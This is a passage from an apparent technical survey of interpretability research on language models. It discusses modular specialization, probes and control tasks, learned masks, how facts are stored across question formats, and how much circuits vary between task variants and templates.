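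Sparsity is another possible explanation, even if energy costs are ruled out. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) found that training with a penalty that favours sparse networks produced compact, task-selective subnetworks alongside shared computation, both in simple networks and in a small transformer. Ordinary language models aren't trained with that penalty, but Tigges and colleagues found that their activations can still become sparse. Specialized groups might be a by-product of whatever makes the activations sparse. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) obtained specialized groups by making groups of neurons compete for each input.

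Other work casts doubt on whether a varied set of tasks is enough. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that ordinary gradient training of large networks tends not to find modular solutions even when the task divides into modules, and proposes a training method modelled on the noise in biological neurons to encourage them. This may not contradict Han and colleagues, because the paper is about modular connections, whereas they measured which neurons matter for which tasks. Their four groups of neurons are in the same layers and write to the same residual stream, and the study doesn't test whether neurons in one group connect mainly to one another.

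The likeness to the human brain is also disputed. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* concludes that language models lack the highly localized specialization of some biological systems. It finds clusters of modules whose mix of skills partly resembles the more distributed organization of bird and small mammal brains.

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) built this division into a pretrained model by splitting its layers into four expert modules based on human brain networks and training each to specialize. Removing a module greatly lowers scores on the benchmarks that need it. This shows that a transformer can work with brain-like modules, but not that training would produce them unaided, because the researchers chose the modules.

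Running the 46 tasks on checkpoints saved throughout one model's training would be a better test of where the groups come from. If interference drives specialization, overlap between domains should fall as the model learns more kinds of task. If the groups mainly reflect topics and answer types, they should appear early, before the model can do the reasoning.

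## Probes and learned masks that isolate one task or one fact

Most of the circuit studies so far estimated how much each unit matters and kept the highest-scoring ones. Researchers can also look for the part of a model that handles a task by training a probe to predict the task from the model's activations, or by training a mask that switches units off until the remaining ones do the task. Neither method changes the model's weights, but with both it is hard to separate what the model already had from what the extra training added.

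### What a probe can show

A probe that predicts the task correctly shows that the activations contain information about the task, but the model may not use that information. A large enough probe can also learn to predict the task from its own training data, because activations nearly always identify the input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also trained each probe on a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the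 control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

Control tasks also have a weakness: they assign each word a random label, and the activations encode which word it is, so accuracy on the control task also reflects how easy the word is to recognize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem for a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

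The best control for a probe depends on which shortcut could explain its performance. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than their versions with shuffled labels.

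Researchers can also train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, pretraining contributed little to the result.

### Reading the task from activations

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tested whether a model uses the task information that a probe can read. They gave Llama 3.2 3B Instruct prompts with five solved examples of one of eight tasks, such as writing a word in capitals, repeating it or giving its opposite. A probe (a simple classifier) identified the task 100% of the time from the activation at the last token of the last example. But replacing this activation with its average from another task never made the model switch to that task, at any of the 28 layers. Setting the activation to zero in a middle layer didn't lower accuracy either, so the model can evidently do without this copy of the task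 information.

Replacing the activations at all the example answers together sometimes switched the model to another task. In one of the best cases, the examples repeated words, and inserting activations from the capitals task at layer 8 made the model write capitals 94% of the time. The average success rate over all 56 ordered pairs of tasks was 16.7%, and the pairs that worked had answers of a similar form. The switch failed completely between writing a word in capitals and writing it in capitals followed by a full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the examples mainly convey a template for the answer.

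The claim that changing a single position fails is too broad, though. They didn't replace the activation at the last token before the answer, where function vectors work best. Their prompts still contained the other examples of the original task, which could counteract the change, whereas Hendel and colleagues inserted task vectors into prompts without examples.

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 8B was generally more accurate on tasks that were easier to identify from its activations. The paper tested two sets of tasks, one on finding the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence and the other on applying a logical operation to two binary numbers. To measure a task's decodability, it took the activation just before each answer, found its ten nearest neighbours, and checked whether most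 of them came from the same task. Decodability is the share of correct matches. Patching in the average activation for the right task raised accuracy by up to 14% on the most decodable tasks, but only by about 2% on the least decodable ones.

They then changed the model or the prompt in several ways:

| Version | Decodability, parts of speech | Accuracy | Decodability, binary logic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
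| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Better prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Training the early layers helped most, which fits the idea that they identify the task and later layers carry it out. But the last two rows show that decodability and accuracy can come apart. The better prompt made the part-of-speech tasks almost perfectly readable, yet the model still got only about a third of them right. Fine-tuning the last layers more than doubled accuracy on binary logic without making the task any more readable. (It couldn't have, since later layers don't affect the earlier activations that the measure uses.)

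A probe can also detect something other than the intended task. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation) with 100% accuracy. But the examples of each type came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have distinguished the benchmarks by their vocabulary or layout.

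Sahoo and colleagues subtracted everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to chance, and they conclude that it had detected only format. But in their data, the benchmark's name and the type of reasoning are the same label, so the subtraction would also have removed any real difference in reasoning, and the probe's results can't distinguish the two explanations. Their steering test is more informative. Pushing the activations from one type of reasoning toward another had no clearer effect than pushing them in random directions, since 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well.

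### How to learn a mask

A mask intervenes in the model's computation, so it might seem to avoid the gap between information that is present and information that the model uses. The simplest version gives each frozen weight w a score s and keeps the weight only if its score reaches a threshold τ:

m = 1 if s ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise; weight in use = w · m.

Training adjusts the scores while the weights stay fixed. The obstacle is that m jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient with respect to s is zero almost everywhere and gives training no direction. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, ignores the threshold when computing gradients and updates the score as if it were the mask:

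new s = s − learning rate · (gradient of the loss with respect to m).

Suppose the threshold is 0.010, a weight's score is 0.012, the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient is 0.5. The positive gradient means that the loss would fall if m were smaller, so the update lowers the score to 0.012 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.007. This is below the threshold, so the next pass runs without that weight.

In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Zhao, Lin and colleagues used this method to adapt models to eleven language tasks, learning a separate mask for each. On BERT, an early Google model that produces representations of text, masking scored within 0.7 points of ordinary fine-tuning on every task. On RoBERTa, a similar model, masking was nine points worse on one small dataset but within two points on the others. A mask needs one bit per weight instead of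 32, so it takes about 3% of the memory of a fine-tuned copy.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) used masking as a probe in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. Apart from training a small output layer, their method can only remove parts of the model, so it has less room to learn a task by itself than a classifier with a hidden layer. They let each mask value vary between 0 and 1 during training and penalized keeping weights. The table gives scores out of 100 for masks over BERT's neurons and for the same method on copies of BERT with random weights.

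| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word vectors | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and organizations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The large gaps on grammatical structure and names show that the masks depend heavily on what BERT learned in pretraining. The part-of-speech result is weaker evidence because a word often reveals its own part of speech, so even random layers score 87.5. In trained BERT, the masks for parts of speech kept weights in lower layers than the masks for names did, while in the random copy the kept weights were spread evenly across layers.

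Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for single neurons that can act as classifiers. They used prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors placed before the input. For each neuron in RoBERTa, they measured its average activation at these added positions, then checked how well they could predict the answer from whether its activation was above or below that average. On two tests of whether a review is positive, the best single neuron was right about 92% of the time, as often as the whole prompt-tuned model.

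Adding noise to a task's top neurons lowered accuracy more than adding noise to random neurons did. Noise in the neurons for one sentiment task also hurt other sentiment tasks more than it hurt unrelated ones. The same neurons mattered when Wang, Wen and colleagues adapted the model by other methods that leave neuron weights frozen, so the neurons probably got their roles in pretraining. However, a tuned prompt is itself trained on the task. The neurons it uses are available to the model, but a prompt in ordinary words might not use them in the same way.

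The same problem affects a more recent method that runs only the neurons selected for a task. In *Unplug and Play Language Models*, Yang, Moon and colleagues (2025) removed 65% of a model's parameters for one task at a time, then tuned the prompt again. The smaller model ran up to 1.73 times as fast with no loss of accuracy. This shows that a smaller network can do the task with a prompt trained for it, but not that the full model uses only those neurons for the task.

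### Deletion can create an ability

Suppose one neuron always adds 3 to the score of the right answer and another always subtracts 3, so neither helps the intact model. A mask that deletes the second neuron would improve the model's answers, and someone inspecting the result could mistake the first neuron for the model's circuit for the task, even though the intact model doesn't rely on it for any prompt.

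A mask can make even an untrained network perform a task. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found masks that let a network with random weights recognize handwritten digits with 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) matched the accuracy of a trained dense network using only a mask over random weights.

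Learned masks can also make a random network perform a language task. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) ran a single layer of random weights several times in sequence, applying different masks. The masked network translated German into English with a score of 29.45 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. A fully trained small transformer scores 34.66. With pretrained word vectors and a wider layer, the masked random network reached 34.14. Finding a mask that performs a task therefore does not by itself show that the network already had a circuit for that task that a prompt could recruit.

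This works because a network with 1,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, and training searches among them for one that fits the data. Shen and colleagues got their best results when they kept half the weights, which allows the largest number of different masks. Theorists have since proved that a large enough random network always contains an accurate subnetwork, and recent methods are better at finding one. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) reached 78% accuracy on small images of clothing after removing 90% of the random weights, while random masks that removed as many weights stayed at chance. Masking is still used to teach models new tasks. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that learned masks that weaken a vision-language model's connections by varying amounts outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on all the tasks tested.

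A mask that keeps a task working is therefore weak evidence that the prompt recruits the same units. Cao and colleagues' random baselines help by showing how much of the score the search could have produced without pretraining. A task's failure after a set of units is removed from the intact model is better evidence, because the model must have depended on those units in some way. But a search for units to remove can also mislead, because with hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, it might find an unusual combination that breaks one answer and leaves everything else alone, even if the model doesn't store that answer in any particular place.

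### One fact in several formats

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) uses masks to test whether language models have a single entry for each fact, as a database might for the capital of France, or whether the format of a question determines which parameters supply the answer. The paper calls each format a task.

They first followed the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released intermediate versions. They tested 230 facts in six formats each at 105 points in training. The facts covered capitals, official languages, the locations of landmarks and company headquarters, and the instruments that musicians play.

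A model counted as knowing a fact in a given format when it gave the right answer an average probability above 0.6, on a scale where chance is 0. It counted as competent in a format once it knew at least a quarter of the facts in that format. If all formats draw on a single store of facts, a model that knows a fact in one format should know it in any other format as soon as it is competent in that format. For example, if the model first knows the capital of France in another format at step 80,000 and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000, it should get the multiple-choice question about France right by then.

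The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of facts and formats they could test, and for 50.3% in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model. The failure rate varied with the format:

| Format | Example | Facts that appeared on time |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The question with four cities to choose from | 72.3% |
| Verification | Whether "The capital city of France is Paris" is true | 65.3% |
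| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 49.7% |
| Fill in the blank | "The capital city of France is ___." | 47.4% |
| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is not the capital | 41.9% |
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 31.9% |

This is good evidence against a store that either holds a fact or doesn't and that every format can read equally well, but weaker evidence against a single store in general. The deadline is strict. A model that has just become competent in a format may still miss three-quarters of the facts in that format, and every missed fact that it already knows in another format counts as a failure.

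A fact could also be stored in one place and grow stronger during training. A weak trace might be enough to pick Paris from four cities but not to produce "Paris" unaided. Facts that appeared first in multiple choice or negative multiple choice carried over on time to formats other than verification in only 3% to 42% of cases, whereas facts that appeared first in completion carried over in 62% to 94% of cases. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge than producing one.

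They also tested whether the log-probability of a right answer is the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format. It isn't, and the interaction between the two accounts for 23% of the variance in the final model. But a single shared store of facts could still produce this result if the log-probability rises faster with the strength of the stored fact in some formats than in others.

### A mask for each pair of fact and format

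For the second experiment, Elhelo and colleagues used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They dropped completion, which doesn't suit a chat model, and for some kinds of fact added questions with two steps, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark. They kept only facts that a model already got right in every format. For each fact and format, they learned a mask over all the attention heads and MLP neurons. The training loss has four parts:

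- Necessity. With the selected units set to zero, the probability of the right answer should fall to chance. The loss is (probability − chance)².
- Sufficiency. The researchers replace "France" with meaningless characters such as "xx" and patch in the selected units' activations from the intact prompt. The probability of "Paris" should return to its original value.
- Specificity. Removing the units should change neither the same fact in other formats nor other facts in the same format. Patching them in should not restore those answers either.
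- Sparsity. The mask should select as few units as possible.

Mask training used five wordings of each question, and testing used two others, along with a held-out quarter of the other facts. In one typical case, questions about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a mask's units lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and accuracy on everything else by at most 8%. Patching the units into the corrupted prompt recovered between 69% and 102% of the lost accuracy. In Gemma 2 27B, removing the units lowered accuracy on the target by 10% to 93% and changed accuracy on everything else by at most 2%.

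These units are specific to one fact in one format, so they don't form a subnetwork for the format. Removing the units for France on open questions doesn't stop the model from answering open questions about Spain. The units are much narrower than the task circuits Li and Subramani tested, which lost most of their consistency when they became more specific.

### Producing an answer and choosing one

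Some masks were harder to separate than others. Elhelo and colleagues define the entanglement of a fact and format as the average of three numbers: the share of the target's accuracy that remains after removing the mask, the change in accuracy on other facts, and the change in accuracy on other formats. If removing a mask cuts accuracy on its target by 90% and changes accuracy on other facts by 3% and on other formats by 5%, the entanglement is (0.10 + 0.03 + 0.05)/3 = 0.06.

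Formats in which the model chooses an answer averaged 0.21, compared with 0.11 for formats in which it produces one. The researchers conclude that choosing an answer relies more than producing one on parts shared with other tasks. But ordinary multiple choice scored 0.15, close to open questions (0.12) and filling in blanks (0.13). The higher average for choosing comes mainly from verification (0.25) and negative multiple choice (0.24), which have only two possible answers.

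A high score can also mean either that several tasks share the units or only that the answer is hard to remove. If a mask cuts its target by only 40% and changes the other pairs by the same 3% and 5%, the entanglement rises to 0.23 even though the damage to other tasks is no greater.

Separate evidence suggests that models use dedicated components to answer multiple-choice questions. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing one attention head from the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B lowered its average on four multiple-choice knowledge tests from 52.7% to 24.4%, which is about chance. Scores on two sets of programming problems fell by less than one point. A single head in the first layer is unlikely to hold the knowledge for all four tests, so it probably helps the model handle the format. Elhelo and colleagues' specificity term excludes heads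 like this one from a mask, because removing them would also lower accuracy on other facts in the same format.

### What happens when the model reasons first

Elhelo and colleagues also used the masks to study why models recall more facts when they write out their reasoning before answering. They suspected that reasoning lets a model reach a fact through the units it uses for other question formats. For example, a model answering a true-or-false question about a landmark's location might first write a sentence naming the country, much as it would when answering an open question.

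One experiment removed each mask's units and compared direct answers with answers after reasoning. When Gemma 2 9B was asked for the locations of landmarks, removing the units for the format being tested lowered the accuracy of direct answers by 20% to 72%, depending on the format, but lowered accuracy after reasoning by only 12% to 30%. Removing the units for the other format whose removal did the most damage lowered direct accuracy by at most 8%, but lowered accuracy after reasoning by 11% to 31%. Both results would be expected if reasoning draws on several formats.

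The recovery is convincing evidence that the model has other ways to reach the fact. The extra damage from other formats' masks may have a simpler explanation. Training optimized each mask to leave direct answers in the other formats unchanged, which is largely why performance on them fell by at most 8%. It placed no such constraint on answers after reasoning. The masks may do more harm in any setting their training didn't cover, and a written chain of reasoning has many more tokens in which the damage can cause an error. Testing the masks on direct answers in an entirely new format would show whether the extra damage is specific to reasoning.

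### How strong is the case for separate storage?

The specificity results are partly a product of the method, because the training loss rewarded this kind of separation. Elhelo and colleagues reply that they measured the results on wordings and facts not used in training. This rules out masks that memorize particular sentences, but it doesn't show that the format of the question is the natural way to divide a fact.

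A control similar to Hewitt and Liang's would divide the open-ended questions about capitals by an unimportant feature, such as whether they begin with "What" or "Name", and train one mask for each group with the same loss. If the masks separated those groups as cleanly, the method would be finding whatever division the researcher chose. If they did not, the case that the formats use separate units would be much stronger. Elhelo and colleagues report no control of this kind, and they leave open how many different sets of units encode a fact within one format.

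The training setup also makes the lack of overlap between the masks less surprising. In the main experiment, the researchers trained the masks for a fact one after another and barred each from using units that an earlier one had selected. This rule didn't cause the separation. When they removed it, necessity, sufficiency and specificity were about the same, and the neurons for the same fact in two formats had an average Jaccard index of only 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. But the loss still included the specificity term, which penalizes selecting any unit whose removal hurts the same fact in another format. Because this discourages the masks from sharing units, the 0.05 doesn't estimate how much the two formats share in normal use.

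Elhelo and colleagues argue that a shared store can't explain their results, because removing the store should damage the fact in every format, and removing the machinery that reads it for one format should damage every fact in that format. Their masks did neither. This argument assumes that a mask removes the whole store, but it could remove only part of it. Suppose 100 neurons together represent the capital of France, and open questions depend most on 20 of them while true-or-false questions depend most on another 20. A search for the units behind the open question would find the first 20, and removing them would leave the model's true-or-false answers mostly intact.

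Elhelo and colleagues consider the difference between storing a fact and reading it unimportant here, since anything specific to both a fact and a format already encodes the fact. That is reasonable as a matter of definition. Their experiments support the claim that a question's format changes which units the answer most depends on, but they give less support to the stronger claim that the model stores facts separately for each format.

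### Consequences for unlearning and editing

The distinction matters for removing or changing a fact in a model. If each format has its own store, an edit has to find and change every one of them, but a larger edit to a single store could be enough if the formats rely on different parts of it.

Elhelo and colleagues warn that unlearning or editing a fact in one format may leave it intact in others, or recoverable by reasoning. Earlier studies they cite found that edits often fail to carry over to related questions. The masks don't show how common this problem is, because they were trained to spare other formats, which ordinary editing methods don't try to do. Li and Subramani's shared blocks suggest that an edit could also harm unrelated tasks, while still leaving the fact available to a differently worded question.

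It is fairly easy to test whether an attempt to delete a fact from a model has worked. The tester can ask for the fact in an open question, a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false statement, and then let the model reason before it answers. If the model fails only in the format used for the deletion, it probably still stores the fact.

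## Whether one task always uses the same circuit

A typical circuit study collects several hundred examples of a task, estimates each unit's importance on every example, averages the estimates and keeps the units with the highest averages. Rai and colleagues point out that no step checks whether the model handles all the examples in the same way, and that the procedure always returns one circuit, even if the model has two mechanisms.

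The idea that a prompt recruits units for its task relies on the unchecked assumption that a task always uses the same circuit. Suppose a model adds short numbers with one set of units and long numbers with another. "The addition circuit" would be an average of the two, and its overlap with the translation circuit would not be accurate for either set. Saying that the task recruited the units would also be misleading, since the length of the numbers determined which ones mattered. Li and Subramani's reuse scores suggest that this may be a real problem, because the neurons that matter for one example of a task rarely matter for the next.

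### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues began with a case in which they knew the assumption was false, an equal mixture of two tasks. One task was addition ("10 + 50 ="). The other was entity binding, in which the model reads that a key is in one box and a rose in another, and then has to name the object in one of the boxes. They searched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a circuit on each task alone and on the mixture, keeping the top 5% of edges each time.

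| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the circuit from the mixed data is faithful to both. Its scores alone would not show that it contains two mechanisms.

Averaging explains how this happens. An edge with an effect of 0.8 on addition and none on entity binding averages 0.4, which may still put it in the top 5%. The make-up of the mixed circuit fits this explanation, as 28% of its edges are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in addition's, 55% are only in entity binding's and 2% are in neither.

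Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit kept only about 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it did as well on addition. Addition apparently didn't need the other edges, though an overlap figure would still count them.

### Variants of a single task

To test whether one task always uses the same circuit, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (two or three people in an IOI sentence), the syntax (active or passive) or the domain (names or single letters). They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure when the transferred circuit scored below the tested variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the test scores, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

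Across three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so these totals mostly describe that task. Circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs from sequence completion, the task of continuing a repeated string.

One-way transfer doesn't have to mean different mechanisms. A circuit that can add three numbers should also be able to add two, but one that can add two may not be able to add three, and Rai and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama. Only the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are strong evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. Even those pairs overlapped substantially, with a median Jaccard index of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and about 0.03 for random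 circuits of that size.

The noise estimate also accounts only for the choice of test prompts, though a new sample of discovery prompts would have produced somewhat different circuits. This matters less for the largest failures. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer and overlap both weakened steadily as the positions moved further apart, and random error wouldn't follow the order of the objects.

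Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found a similar division in addition problems given to Gemma 2 2B. Sun sorted the problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and ranked all the model's edges by importance for each kind. Linking kinds whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families. Problems with a longer first number mostly fell into a different family from those with a longer second number.

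Gemma's accuracy at addition depends on the order of the numbers, even though the sum does not. It got 70% of problems right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, and 47% when the two-digit number came first. This gap makes it more likely that the families reflect a real difference in how the model works. The count of five families means little, though, because it depends on the correlation cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.4, all 64 kinds of problem form one family, which Sun takes as a sign that some components matter for arithmetic in general.

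### Grouping the examples before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples by mechanism before looking for circuits. Their version works in four steps:

1. Estimate the importance of every edge on each example separately.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total importance.
3. Compress each example's pattern of marked edges to 20 numbers, and use a clustering algorithm to group examples with similar patterns.
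4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The algorithm receives no labels for the task or variant an example came from. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion examples in GPT-2 Small, it formed seven groups, none of which contained examples of both tasks. Circuits from the IOI groups were faithful to IOI and had faithfulness close to zero on sequence completion, while the reverse was true of circuits from the sequence completion groups.

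For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the clusters separated the IOI variants almost perfectly and placed 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples in a group dominated by their own variant. The resulting circuits showed a clear boundary between the variants in four of the seven cases. Splitting any dataset gives circuits that differ a little, so Rai and colleagues also split the data at random, and the circuits from those splits showed a clear boundary in two cases.

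For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. Within a task, the researchers also had to set the number of groups in advance because the automatic method created too many. The procedure can therefore support a division that a researcher already suspects, but it can't yet reliably discover one. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses.

### How much circuits vary when the task stays the same

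Any claim that two prompts use different circuits needs a baseline, because circuits differ even between two samples of the same data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) patched every edge of GPT-2 Small individually to get exact effects, and found that an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With basic attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the variation often exceeded the average. The approximation therefore accounts for only part of the variation.

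They then resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the circuit search each time. Across three small models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, which means circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. After paraphrasing the prompts, the average index was 0.80, so paraphrasing changed the circuits less on average than resampling did. However, they didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, so the two averages cover different tasks.

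Rai and colleagues' least similar group of pairs had a median overlap of 0.45, not far below the 0.56 that redrawing alone can produce, although the models and circuit sizes differ. Their transfer failures are better evidence of separate mechanisms than the overlaps are.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index stays above 0.8 when the data are redrawn. They also found that changing the search settings could lower a circuit's overlap with the most typical one to below 0.1 in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. But this comparison is mostly between circuits that can't do the task. They had between 3 and 33 edges, and on IOI they disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

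Better estimates of each unit's contribution remove some of the noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) modifies integrated gradients, which multiply a unit's average gradient by the total change in its activation. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 4 in the first half of the path from the corrupted input to the clean one, then stays at 4. If the gradient of the score is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, the real contribution is 4, but integrated gradients give 0.5 × 4 = 2. The new method multiplies each gradient by the change in activation at that point, which gives 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4. When Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, the new method's circuits agreed with one another at least as well as the older method's.

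They also warn against reading much into faithfulness on a single prompt, because the measure divides by how far the full model's score moves between the corrupted and clean inputs. If a circuit misses the model's score by 0.5 and the model's score moves by 4, the error is 0.125. If the model's score moves by only 0.05, the same miss gives an error of 10. They found one sentence whose error reached about 20, even though the circuit's output wasn't wildly different from the model's.

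Even perfect estimates might not identify a single circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) learned a mask over GPT-2's edges that preserved its performance on IOI, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first result. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

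Chen and colleagues conclude that a model normally contains many mechanisms for one task, but there is some reason for doubt in their results. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for guessing between two names, even though the remaining network contained 93% of the second circuit's edges. So the second circuit works alone but doesn't preserve accuracy when the rest of the remaining network runs too, perhaps because the 96 shared edges are essential or because other edges interfere. Shen and colleagues also showed with random networks that a learned mask can produce an ability that the intact model doesn't get from those units. It is safer to conclude that two circuits with little overlap may come from the same prompts in the same model, so low overlap alone doesn't show that two prompts use different mechanisms.

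### Templates

Stronger evidence comes from comparing the variation between templates with the variation within each one. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences from several templates and found a circuit for each sentence in GPT-2 Small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. Noise would have reduced the overlap within groups too, so the template must affect the circuit. They also found template-dependent circuits for the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia 160M.

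Wu and colleagues argue from this that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. That doesn't quite follow, because an unlimited number of templates could still use a small number of circuits, and the agreement experiment found two. Whether a complete circuit is within reach depends on how fast the number of circuits grows as researchers add templates, which remains unknown.

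An intervention tested on only a few templates may still fail, or backfire, on others. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched in a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence, but it made the model favour singular verbs in another.

They also tested whether sparse training, which leaves a model with few non-zero weights and smaller circuits, might force it to use the same circuit for different templates. In models trained on code, the overlap between templates did increase with sparsity, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, by a comparable amount for one of the two tasks. A model with fewer parts to choose from will reuse them more, whether or not it uses the same method for different templates.

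### Tracing a circuit from a single prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging altogether. Their method explains why each attention head attends where it does on one prompt. A head's raw attention score between the current position d and an earlier position s is

score = x_d · Ω · x_s,

where x_d and x_s are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and Ω is a matrix built from the head's weights. A standard decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions. The head attends strongly when the current position has a large component along one direction and the earlier position has a large component along its partner.

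Because the stream is a sum, the score also splits into contributions from each earlier component along each direction. Franco and colleagues call each of these contributions a signal. They remove the strongest signals one by one until the head's attention falls below a threshold. For example, if a head puts 70% of its attention on "Mary", the threshold is 30%, and removing two signals lowers the attention to 25%, they add those two to the circuit. They start with the heads that directly affect the answer, then repeat the procedure for the heads that sent each signal.

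All of this takes a single run of the model. Because the method needs no corrupted prompt, it can find units that would behave identically on both prompts of a pair, which activation patching misses. But it doesn't trace what made an MLP block send a signal.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. The answer is the name mentioned first in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and the name mentioned second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into two families by name order, with no clear division by wording. In Pythia 160M, they split into many smaller families by wording.

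The two families in GPT-2 share many signals. They differ mainly in what reaches head 9 in layer 9, a mover head. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that automated labelling describes as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer comes first, that cue can't work, and the head receives more general signals about repeated structure. The copying step is the same, but the prompt changes how the model finds the name to copy.

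The labels are the weakest part of this account, but the split into families doesn't depend on them. A language model wrote each label from examples of text that produced the signal, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals had labels that fit better than chance when tested.

Franco and colleagues then tested the multilingual model mGPT on IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. All four languages used common components. The circuits grouped first by name order, regardless of language, and then by language within each order. The signals between shared components are therefore partly specific to each language. Comparing only the heads, as Gidi and colleagues did, would not reveal this.

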